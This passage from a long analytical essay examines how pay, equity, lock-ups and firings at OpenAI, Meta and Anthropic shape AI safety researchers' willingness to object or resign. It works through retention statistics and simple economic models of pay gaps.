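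The IAEA also warned against undue haste in 1991, so Robinson's complaint is about safety culture in its original sense. A pay cap could address it only indirectly. A cap might slow down people who hurry because they want their shares to rise, but probably not those who hurry because a rival is about to release a similar model.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring of its models, and making sure they did not become more capable than the company could safely manage. These measures address Robinson's examples more than his argument, since a company can improve its monitoring and still rush. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, Astra, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That is stronger evidence of a working safety culture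 than a statement is, because shelving a launch costs money.

Some readers wanted to know how much money Robinson had made. One commenter quoted in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, joked that people find their moral compass once their descendants no longer need to work. Commenters also proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose their shareholding and how much of it they have sold.

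Disclosure would help readers judge a critic's motives. But the joke also has a less cynical reading, that people who can afford to lose their jobs may be freer to voice doubts they already had. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, during which its valuation rose more than eighteenfold. His own holdings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether money affected his decision or its timing.

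If people wait until they are rich or have left, their warnings arrive late. Robinson's essay could not change any of the twelve launches whose safety reports he had overseen. Ending the exit agreements made it safer for people to explain why they resigned, but a company that wants to prevent accidents needs to hear objections before a launch, from people who could still lose their jobs or money by objecting.

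### Three dismissals in October 2026

Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The press reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

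The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, answered a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that employees would have to guess what was allowed if they could be fired in October for conduct that was normal in September. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.

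OpenAI called the conduct of the three safety researchers it fired a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The public evidence cannot settle the dispute, which depends on what the three shared and with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reasons to keep that secret, since it could help an attacker. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, also thought that safety researchers should not be free to disclose any technical secret they like, but said OpenAI had to explain what kind of information could justify a step as damaging as the firings.

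The law probably offers little help to the three who were dismissed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that California protects people who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He added that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not have legal protection. The federal bill would not clearly cover them either. The Right to Warn letter had asked companies for a channel to an independent organization, and these dismissals suggest why clear rules for that channel matter.

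An earlier dispute was similar. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed releasing erotic content on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's summary. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders cannot tell whether either dismissal was retaliation, and employees often can't either. Employees may become more careful about speaking up even if the company had good grounds each time.

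Some evidence counts against a general climate of fear, at least before October. Korbak and colleagues write that staff had been able to disagree openly, and that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) notes that all three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before their firing. But signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, and this letter asked for action across the industry rather than accusing OpenAI of anything.

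The dismissals also show that equity can still discourage people from speaking. Under OpenAI's 2024 promise, someone it fires should keep her vested shares, but she would normally forfeit the unvested ones. If the employee in the earlier example, who has $5 million in shares, had a frank conversation with an outside tester that carried a 5 percent risk of dismissal, her expected cost would be about $140,000, and she would gain nothing financially. OpenAI could reduce that cost without changing anyone's pay by stating exactly what staff may share with which outside groups. Korbak and colleagues ask for clear procedures of this kind. An employee would then know in advance that she could discuss a danger with METR without losing her shares.

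## Meta's nine-figure offers and Anthropic's fixed pay levels

OpenAI's exit agreements made it expensive to leave the company and criticize it. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers away from rival AI companies, offering some of them packages reported at $100 million or more. OpenAI responded by paying many of its technical staff to stay. Anthropic kept its fixed pay levels, refused to match any offer and seems to have lost few people. This is weaker evidence than several press reports suggested that a mission and fair treatment can keep employees from leaving for more money. The best-known retention figures predate Meta's offers, and Anthropic's value roughly tripled between March and September 2025, which gave employees with equity a financial reason to stay.

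### What Meta offered

In June 2025, Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that Altman was exaggerating, that only a few candidates for senior jobs had received such offers, and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. MacLellan (2025) reports in *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* that multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly packages at least as large. Meta has not published the terms, so it is unclear how much of the money was guaranteed.

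| Reported offer | How well established it is |
|---|---|
| Signing bonuses or yearly packages of $100 million or more | Multiple sources confirmed them; Meta said few people received such offers |
| More than $200 million to a researcher at Apple | Press reports |
| $250 million over four years to the co-founder of a start-up | Press reports |
| Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years to Andrew Tulloch | Press reports; Meta disputed the figure |

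The largest figure, the $1.5 billion offer to Tulloch, is also the least reliable. According to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Wall Street Journal, that was the most he could have received if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did extremely well. Tulloch, who had co-founded the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned the offer down, then joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount.

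### Who left Meta's new laboratory

Most of the famous recruits went to TBD Lab, a small team inside a division of thousands called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Early reports of departures often confused the lab with the division. TipRanks' *Employees depart Meta Superintelligence Labs months after launch, BI reports* counts at least eight people who left the division in its first two months, but most had worked on Meta's AI infrastructure for years. Meta told The Verge that only one active member of TBD Lab, Ethan Knight, had left by then, less than a month after joining. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that two others whom the press had counted, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, never started there.

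The early departures are therefore poor evidence that people who come for money soon leave. They might be better evidence of resentment among veterans, who could see newcomers earning many times their own pay. But Meta called the departures normal, and nobody has shown that pay was the reason.

One recruit seems to have wanted something besides money. Shengjia Zhao, an original developer of ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork to do so, according to a Financial Times report summarized by The Decoder. Meta then gave him the title of chief AI scientist. Meta responded that he had led the laboratory from the start, which doesn't contradict the report that he nearly left.

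Tulloch left Meta in September 2026. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed his departure until Meta launched a new family of models, and that his reasons were unclear. According to *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026), he went to Anthropic to work on making its models train and run more efficiently. The recipient of the largest reported offer therefore joined a company that refuses to bid for staff. He may have preferred Anthropic's work, but the company was also about to list its shares. Meta could still attract senior people. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that it had hired Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, from OpenAI a few weeks earlier.

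### OpenAI's bonuses, share sale and vesting

Burleigh (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* that at least seven people had left OpenAI for Meta by August 2025. Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers and that he would not match them. But in August OpenAI announced special bonuses for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The most sought-after researchers were to receive several million dollars each and engineers typically a few hundred thousand, paid quarterly over two years.

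These bonuses made leaving more costly. If OpenAI promised an engineer $800,000 in eight payments, she would give up $600,000 by leaving after the second. She would presumably lose the same amount if OpenAI dismissed her, so the bonus gave her another reason not to annoy her managers. The bonuses also widened pay gaps, both between technical staff and everyone else and among technical staff.

Two other changes gave OpenAI employees more freedom. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. In December, the company ended its vesting cliff, which it had already cut from a year to six months. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that this should let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any equity.

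Suppose a new engineer at OpenAI has $4.8 million in shares that vest at $100,000 a month over four years. If the company dismissed her after five months, she would leave with nothing under the old vesting cliff and with $500,000 without it. Simo was talking about risks in people's work, but the change also protects someone who objects to a release in her first months. The protection is only partial, because she would still lose the other $4.3 million.

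### Anthropic's refusal to match

Amodei explained Anthropic's pay policy in a late July 2025 podcast interview, a transcript of which was published by The Singju Post. The company assigns each new employee a level and does not negotiate it. When Meta began approaching his staff, he wrote to the whole company that it would not change this system in response to individual offers. Amodei argued that you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "throws a dart at a dartboard and hits your name".

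He said, without giving numbers, that far fewer people had left Anthropic for Meta than had left other companies, and that some had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) names two engineers who reportedly moved to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin.

Amodei gave fairness as his reason for not matching Meta's offers, and belief in the mission as the reason people stayed. He also called the refusal a "unifying moment" for the company. If he is right, fixed pay levels may have helped morale, but people stayed mainly because of the mission, and a company whose staff did not believe in its mission could copy the pay rule and still lose them.

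Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay doesn't seem to have put off applicants. According to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), 88 percent of people offered technical jobs there accepted. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, wrote the article with one of Anthropic's recruiters, so it is not independent. Anthropic also interviews every candidate about its culture before making an offer, which probably screens out many of those who care most about pay.

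### What the retention figures measure

Anthropic's retention became famous through an earlier report by SignalFire (2025), a firm that invests in AI start-ups. SignalFire used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate what share of employees who had joined at least two years earlier stayed through their second year. The share was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Burleigh describes Anthropic's figure as the rate for people hired over the last two years, which makes it sound more recent than it is. According to Jackson, the Anthropic employees it covers joined between 2021 and early 2023.

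SignalFire published the report on May 20, 2025, before Meta's recruiting drive began, and used data from 2023 and 2024, so the report can't show how well any company resisted Meta's offers. Anthropic was also small in early 2023. If 200 of its employees qualified for the count, its lead over DeepMind would be four people. DeepMind has announced no rule against negotiating pay, so its nearly equal result weakens the case that fixed levels explain Anthropic's.

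Meta's 64 percent figure is very weak evidence about AI researchers. It covers the entire company, because LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI division separately. It also does not separate people who quit from people who lost their jobs, and Meta laid off about 21,000 people in late 2022 and 2023.

A two-year rate also sounds more dramatic than a yearly one. If r is the share of employees who remain after two years and people leave at a steady pace, the share who leave each year is

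1 − √r

That gives attrition rates of 10.6 percent at Anthropic and 18.1 percent at OpenAI. SignalFire (2026) reports attrition of about 9 percent among engineers at twelve large technology companies. Anthropic's rate was good for a young company, since people are more likely to leave in their first two years than later, but it was not extraordinary. The 2026 report did not update the figures for individual AI labs.

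More recent data compare how many people join a company with how many leave. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives SignalFire's 2025 ratios for engineers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports ratios from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies.

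| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure, 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Both firms put Anthropic first, but their estimates of its lead differ widely. They count different jobs, and SignalFire's ratios cover a year that ended in the summer of 2025, when Meta's hiring drive had barely begun. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that retention at the start-ups is hard to assess because the companies are so young.

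These ratios also depend on how fast a company is growing. If g is a year's growth and d the number of departures, both as shares of the headcount at the start of the year, the ratio of arrivals to departures is

1 + g/d

A company that loses 10 percent of its staff in a year but still grows by 150 percent has 16 arrivals per departure. One that loses the same share and grows by 20 percent has three, although its employees are no more likely to leave.

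Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent at OpenAI since 2022. If those rates also held in 2025, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost about 7 percent of its starting headcount and OpenAI about 21 percent. This rough estimate suggests that growth explains only part of the difference. It is probably the best public evidence that Anthropic kept its technical staff unusually well in the year of Meta's offers.

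Zeki's data are less informative about why people moved. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic and 21 percent to Meta, so two companies with opposite pay policies drew similar shares. Five current and former DeepMind employees, none of whom cited fixed pay levels, told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

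### The rising value of Anthropic's shares

Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company was close to raising money at a $170 billion valuation when Amodei gave his interview. In September it raised at $183 billion. Anyone who left for Meta that summer gave up unvested shares that were quickly rising in value.

Suppose an engineer had unvested shares worth $10 million in March. Ignoring the effect of new investment, they were worth about $30 million by September. Meta offers her $100 million over the period in which those shares would vest. If U is the value of her unvested shares now, m the multiple by which she expects them to rise and M the offer from Meta, she does better financially by staying when

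mU > M

She would need to expect her shares to slightly more than triple again. That was a gamble, but not an absurd one for someone who had just seen them triple. Anthropic's value rose far more than that before its stock market listing in November 2026. She might have needed little idealism to refuse $100 million.

A colleague with only $2 million in unvested shares would have needed them to rise fiftyfold to match a $100 million offer. If she also refused, money can hardly explain her decision. Anthropic presumably knows who turned Meta down and how much unvested equity each of them held. If people with small stakes refused about as often as people with large ones, that would strongly support Amodei's view, but the company has not published those figures.

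The available testimony is mixed. Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto economist who has spoken with several of the researchers, told MacLellan that many of them thought their equity in a smaller company might be worth more than the offer. Others told him they cared more about the mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilization. Amodei has cited belief in both the equity and the mission when explaining why people stay.

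OpenAI is a partial counterexample. Its valuation also roughly tripled between late 2024 and October 2025, yet it lost more people to Meta. The profit cap may be one reason. Longer-serving employees were probably approaching it that summer, so a further rise in OpenAI's value would have earned them little. OpenAI was also the larger company, so Meta may have made more offers there.

There is some evidence that people will accept lower pay for work they value. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, cite studies in which industry jobs that let researchers publish could pay roughly 20 percent less than similar jobs that did not. That difference is substantial, but much too small to explain why someone would refuse ten times her salary.

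### Prizes, sabotage and fair wages

Economists have good theoretical arguments both for wide pay gaps and for narrow ones. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen compared promotion to a tournament. Imagine two equally able engineers who earn $400,000 and compete for one job that pays $900,000. If extra work raises one engineer's chance of winning from 50 to 54 percent, it is worth 4 percent of the $500,000 gap, or $20,000 a year, to her. If the better job paid only $500,000, the same work would be worth $4,000. In general, she will make the effort when

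Δp(W − L) > c

where W and L are the pay of the winner and the loser, Δp is the increase in her chance of winning and c is what the effort costs her. The more that luck decides the result, the less her effort raises her chance, and the larger the gap has to be. AI research involves a lot of luck, so the theory recommends large prizes.

Anthropic can still run a tournament for promotion from one fixed pay level to the next. Meta's offers work less well as a tournament, because they reward people for what they did elsewhere. The offers may encourage researchers across the industry to build a reputation, but they give Meta's existing engineers little reason to work harder.

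Lazear pointed out in 1989 that each engineer can also improve her chance of winning the prize by making her rival do worse. If withholding a useful result would lower the rival's chance by four percentage points, it is worth the same $20,000 to her as the extra work. A larger prize therefore encourages sabotage as well as effort, and Lazear concluded that companies should narrow pay gaps where employees depend on each other's help.

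A larger prize could help or hurt safety. An engineer competing for promotion has a reason to point out flaws in her rival's model, but she also has a reason to hide flaws in her own. A reporting culture, in James Reason's sense, depends mainly on people admitting their own mistakes, so a large prize probably does it more harm than good.

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen made a different argument for narrow gaps in 1990. In their model, employees who earn less than they consider fair work less hard, in proportion to the shortfall. If w is an employee's pay and w* the pay she considers fair, her effort as a share of full effort is

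e = min(w/w*, 1)

Suppose a hundred engineers each earn $400,000 and consider it fair. One gets a $4 million offer, and the company matches it. If the others now think $500,000 would be fair, their effort drops to 80 percent. The raise costs the company $3.6 million a year, and the lost effort of the other 99 is worth another $7.9 million at their current pay. Matching the offer would make sense only if the engineer was worth more than $11.5 million a year above her present salary.

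The result depends on whom the engineers compare themselves with. Those who compare themselves with former colleagues who went to Meta may feel underpaid even if Anthropic refuses every request for a raise. Amodei's dartboard remark can be read partly as an attempt to prevent this. If Meta picks people more or less at random, what it pays them is not evidence of what anyone else deserves.

### How people react to colleagues' pay

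David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez tested such comparisons at the University of California in a study published in 2012. They told a random selection of employees about a new website that listed everyone's salary, then surveyed them and other employees. People who earned less than the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for other work, while those who earned more than the median were no happier than before. But the survey measured intentions, and people who say they may look for a job often stay.

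Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani measured workers' actual behavior in a study published in 2018. They hired 378 Indian manufacturing workers for a month, put them in teams of three and paid them flat daily wages. In some teams everyone earned the same, while in others pay depended on how productive each worker had been at the start. This let them compare workers who earned the same wage, some of whom had better-paid teammates.

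Workers with better-paid teammates produced 0.45 standard deviations less, and their attendance was 18 percentage points lower. They lost a day's wages for each day they missed, so they were giving up money to avoid working on an unequal team. Workers from unequal teams also cooperated less well in games at the end of the experiment. However, these effects mostly disappeared when workers could easily see that a better-paid teammate produced more.

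This last finding matters most for AI companies. A $10 million salary may do little damage if everyone on the team agrees that the recipient is exceptional, but research contributions are hard to measure, and a team may disagree for years about whose idea made a model work. Amodei claims that the colleague is "just as skilled", and people resent a pay gap when they believe that. If Meta chose its recruits well, the claim is wrong, and Meta's pay gaps may cause less trouble than he expects.

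Both studies support a modest version of Amodei's argument, that matching a few offers can hurt everyone who doesn't get one, but neither involved people who were already rich or anything as dangerous as advanced AI. Anthropic's shares could cause the same resentment, since two people at the same level can end up with very different gains. But employees may accept that those who joined earlier took a bigger risk.

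### Whether one researcher can be worth $250 million

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, published the best-known argument against star pay in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that the lone genius is largely a myth and that money is better spent on strong institutions. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which larger teams consistently had more impact, even after the researchers allowed for self-citation. The most highly cited scientists also tend to have their greatest successes with many co-authors, and Nobel laureates' teams have grown over time. Sanders and Schneier want universities to pay junior researchers more and limit pay growth for the most prominent.

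The evidence on teams weakens the case for star pay less than it may seem to. A team of fifty can have more impact than a team of five and still owe much of its success to two or three members. Good scientists may also find it easier to assemble large teams. Showing that stars are overpaid would require knowing how much worse the same team would do without them, and none of these studies measures that.

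The case for paying stars rests on how much the companies spend on everything else. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, a researcher paid $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year, pays for herself by making that computing 0.125 percent more useful than the next-best candidate would have. "Nobody wants to fool around with a second-rate team," Agrawal told MacLellan. He also expects the AI market to resemble internet search, in which one company took most of the business. People who use a model help to improve it, which would make an early lead hard to overcome.

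This is a fairly strong argument that some researchers could be worth such sums, but the company has to know which ones. Anton Osika, who runs the software company Lovable, said he might pay more for the perfect engineer if he knew who that was. Companies that can't tell will overpay some people and annoy the others. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organizational culture at Berkeley, warns that a company built around stars also suffers badly when one leaves. But she also thinks culture never makes up for pay below the market.

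Star pay may be a good investment for one company and still bad for science as a whole. If Meta hires a researcher from a rival, much of Meta's gain is the rival's loss. Sanders and Schneier worry mainly about universities, which lose people who would have published openly and criticized the industry. They cite an estimate that young, highly cited AI researchers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

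### What Anthropic compressed, and whether it affects safety

Anthropic compressed starting pay within each level, but not the pay gaps between levels or the later value of anyone's shares. An engineer who received shares in March 2025 would have seen their value roughly triple by September, when a colleague might have been joining at the same level. This is a much more limited form of pay compression than a pay-ratio cap like the one at Ben & Jerry's.

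Fixed pay levels may still help safety, because a safety researcher and a star engineer at the same level get the same offer. When companies bid for individuals, pay depends on whom rivals want to hire, and rivals seem to have been most eager to hire people who make models more capable. A company that matched every offer might soon pay those people several times as much as the people who test its models for danger. Staff would notice that difference, and James Reason thought the standing of a safety department was a useful sign of an organization's priorities. The benefit of fixed levels depends on Anthropic promoting safety researchers as readily as other staff, and there is no public data on that.

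Meta's packages could affect risk more directly. If most of an offer's value depends on top bonuses and exceptional share performance, as Tulloch's reportedly did, it is convex like a stock option and gives its holder a reason to favor gambles. Someone due $62.5 million a year would also lose a great deal of money if dismissed, which is a reason not to oppose a launch, at least until she has collected enough that the rest no longer matters to her. The Decoder summarizes reports that Zuckerberg pressed the laboratory to move faster toward superintelligence. Meta dismissed the reports as rumor. Nobody has shown that pay changed what Meta's researchers were willing to release or say.

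Anthropic's high retention also does not show that its staff think it is careful. 凤凰网科技 reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in the same week that Tulloch's departure from Meta became public, out of fear that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build a technology they might not be able to control.

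## Anthropic's staff wealth and its 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic, a company known for its caution about AI, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and thousands of people who worked there became millionaires, at least on paper. Its leaders had already begun to worry that newer staff were joining for the money. So far there is better evidence that they worried than that the money has done any harm. Staff who probably hold valuable shares have warned publicly about AI, and the company has restricted some of its products. But in February 2026, as its valuation climbed, it dropped a promise to stop training more capable models unless it could make them safe. Competition explains that decision at least as well as pay does.

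### How rich the staff became

Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold in the twenty months before the listing.

| Date | Valuation | Multiple of the March 2025 valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 1 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 3 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | $965 billion | 16 |
| November 2026, at the offer price of $83 a share | $1.5 trillion | 24 |

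Individual shares rose by less than the company's valuation because the company issued new ones to investors. The engineer in the earlier example turned down $100 million from Meta while holding unvested shares worth $30 million in September 2025. Ignoring the new issues, those shares would have been worth about $246 million at the offer price. Even if the new issues had halved that amount, she would have come out ahead once the shares vested.

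*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average strike price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, holders would gain about $144 billion from the options, and the other awards would be worth about $91 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees. These totals probably include awards that have not vested.

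Most employees have much less than the average. Cameron cites estimates that nearly all employees became millionaires, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. By these estimates, the typical employee would have around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. As in the earlier examples, much of this gap depends on when people joined.

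With 2.9 billion options and awards spread over 5,300 people, a one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of the average employee's holdings by about $550,000. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) puts a senior software engineer's base salary at $320,000 to $405,000 a year. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026), so the average employee lost nearly $13 million on paper. By December 4 the price was about 45 percent above the offer price, according to Fortune.

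The options have lost most of the convexity that rewards gambling, because their strike price is $2.91 and the share price is $83. A 10 percent fall in the share price cuts an option's value by 10.4 percent, so option holders have about as much to lose as shareholders. But like the ordinary shares in the example of the $2 trillion accident, the options give holders no financial reason to care about harm beyond the company's own collapse.

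### When staff can sell, and what they can vote on

A lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling their shares for some time after a listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of the group's locked-up holdings from the first trading day. Fore reports that another 35 percent can be sold after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. The remaining shares can be sold in stages over the following year.

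Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested shares and the price stays flat. She could sell $1 million of them at once and another $3.5 million in early 2027. If she made a public allegation that lowered the price by 2.8 percent, the average fall in the whistleblowing research, she would lose $280,000 before selling any shares or $154,000 after selling 45 percent of them. Criticism would therefore cost her the most in the first months after the listing. Later, she could also better afford to lose her job. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes New York Times reporting that many employees plan to buy family homes and support relatives.

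If wealth frees people to speak, Anthropic's staff should become more openly critical during 2027. More of them will probably also leave that year, which will raise the same questions about critics' motives as David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI did.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and generally choose a majority of its directors. The founders control a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, and the listing gave employees shares that can vote only on a few questions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

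If he is right, the people who would gain most from a higher share price can override trustees chosen partly because they have no financial stake in it. OpenAI's 2019 rule, by contrast, kept directors with stakes out of such decisions. But the founders apparently need employees' support to overrule the trust, so cautious employees could also protect the trust.

### The stock-to-zero question

In February 2026 Amodei said Anthropic had done "an extraordinarily good job" of making everyone feel the mission, and that staff trusted one another to be there "for the right reason" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). Later that year, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Press reports in the first half of 2026 gave the company about 2,500 employees, and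 it had about 5,300 by the end of September. If both figures are right, most of the staff joined after the shares had made earlier employees rich.

Every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. One applicant, quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question*, recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference.

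Accounts also differ on when Anthropic began asking the question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that candidates heard it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said there was a culture interview from the first day. These accounts could all be true if the question was added to the interview later. But if candidates heard the question in 2025, Anthropic was asking it before the steepest rise in its valuation, so the press may be wrong to treat it as a response to the coming listing.

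The question can identify candidates who have never thought about such a choice, or who think no safety concern could justify it. It also warns people who join, as OpenAI's investment documents warned investors in 2019, which makes it harder for them to claim later that the company misled them.

As a test of motives it is weak, because the right answer is obvious and costs nothing to give. Suppose half the applicants care mainly about the mission, and 90 percent of them satisfy the interviewer. If 40 percent of the other applicants do too, the share of mission-driven people among those who pass is

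(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69%

If coaching raises the 40 percent to 85, the share falls to 51 percent, and Anthropic learns almost nothing from the question. Some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching, according to Fore. The founder of one interview-preparation company spoke of a $200,000 gain in salary. With that gain, a $4,000 course pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points. Since August 2026, candidates have also been able to read the question in the press for free.

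Interviewers may even penalize honesty. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is a single anonymous account, but almost anyone would be unhappy to lose millions of dollars, and a reporting culture depends on people who will admit something awkward to a person with power over them. Anthropic also asks candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. That question is probably more informative, because a detailed story about the past is harder to invent than a view about a hypothetical future.

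A new recruit answers the stock question before she owns any shares. She faces a harder test years later, when she has $10 million at stake and a colleague proposes delaying a release. Anthropic may also have told investors less than it told job candidates about what caution could cost. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to accept real costs for safety in the prospectus, although it did tell investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct.

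### The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent

According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders each hold about 240 million shares. Each stake was worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy, which would total about $111 billion and leave each founder with about $4 billion. Amodei presents the pledge as a response to his fear that extreme concentration of wealth "will break society", not as a safety measure.

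The pledge changes a founder's incentives less than its size suggests. If the share price doubles, what she keeps still doubles, from $4 billion to $8 billion. Suppose she judges outcomes by proportional changes in her wealth, like the option holder in the banking example, and can either take S for certain or gamble on A or B with equal odds. Without a pledge, she gambles when

√(AB) > S

With the pledge, she gambles when

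√(0.2A × 0.2B) > 0.2S

The two conditions are the same because the 0.2 cancels out. A $4 billion profit cap would leave her with the same amount at the offer price, but she would gain nothing from a further rise.

A founder who takes the pledge seriously will also care about how much good the donated 80 percent can do. If her fortune doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion, the extra $4 billion she kept would add little to her private life, but the extra $16 billion she donated might let a charity do nearly twice as much good. She may therefore be more willing to gamble with the money she intends to donate than with the rest. OpenAI's nonprofit had a similar reason to hope for enormous returns.

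The cash the founders have already received may do more than the pledge to make caution affordable. Together they realized nearly $2 billion from the listing, or about $280 million each before tax, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). All seven would therefore stay rich even if a safety decision made the stock worthless.

Amodei has written that people leading the AI boom should be willing to give up "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. The founders keep their control because their special voting share is separate from the shares they have promised to give away.

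### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long social media post. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

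Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no vested shares, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Employees have to stay six months before any shares vest. The size of his grant is not public, but if it was worth $8 million over four years, waiting two more months would have brought him $1 million.

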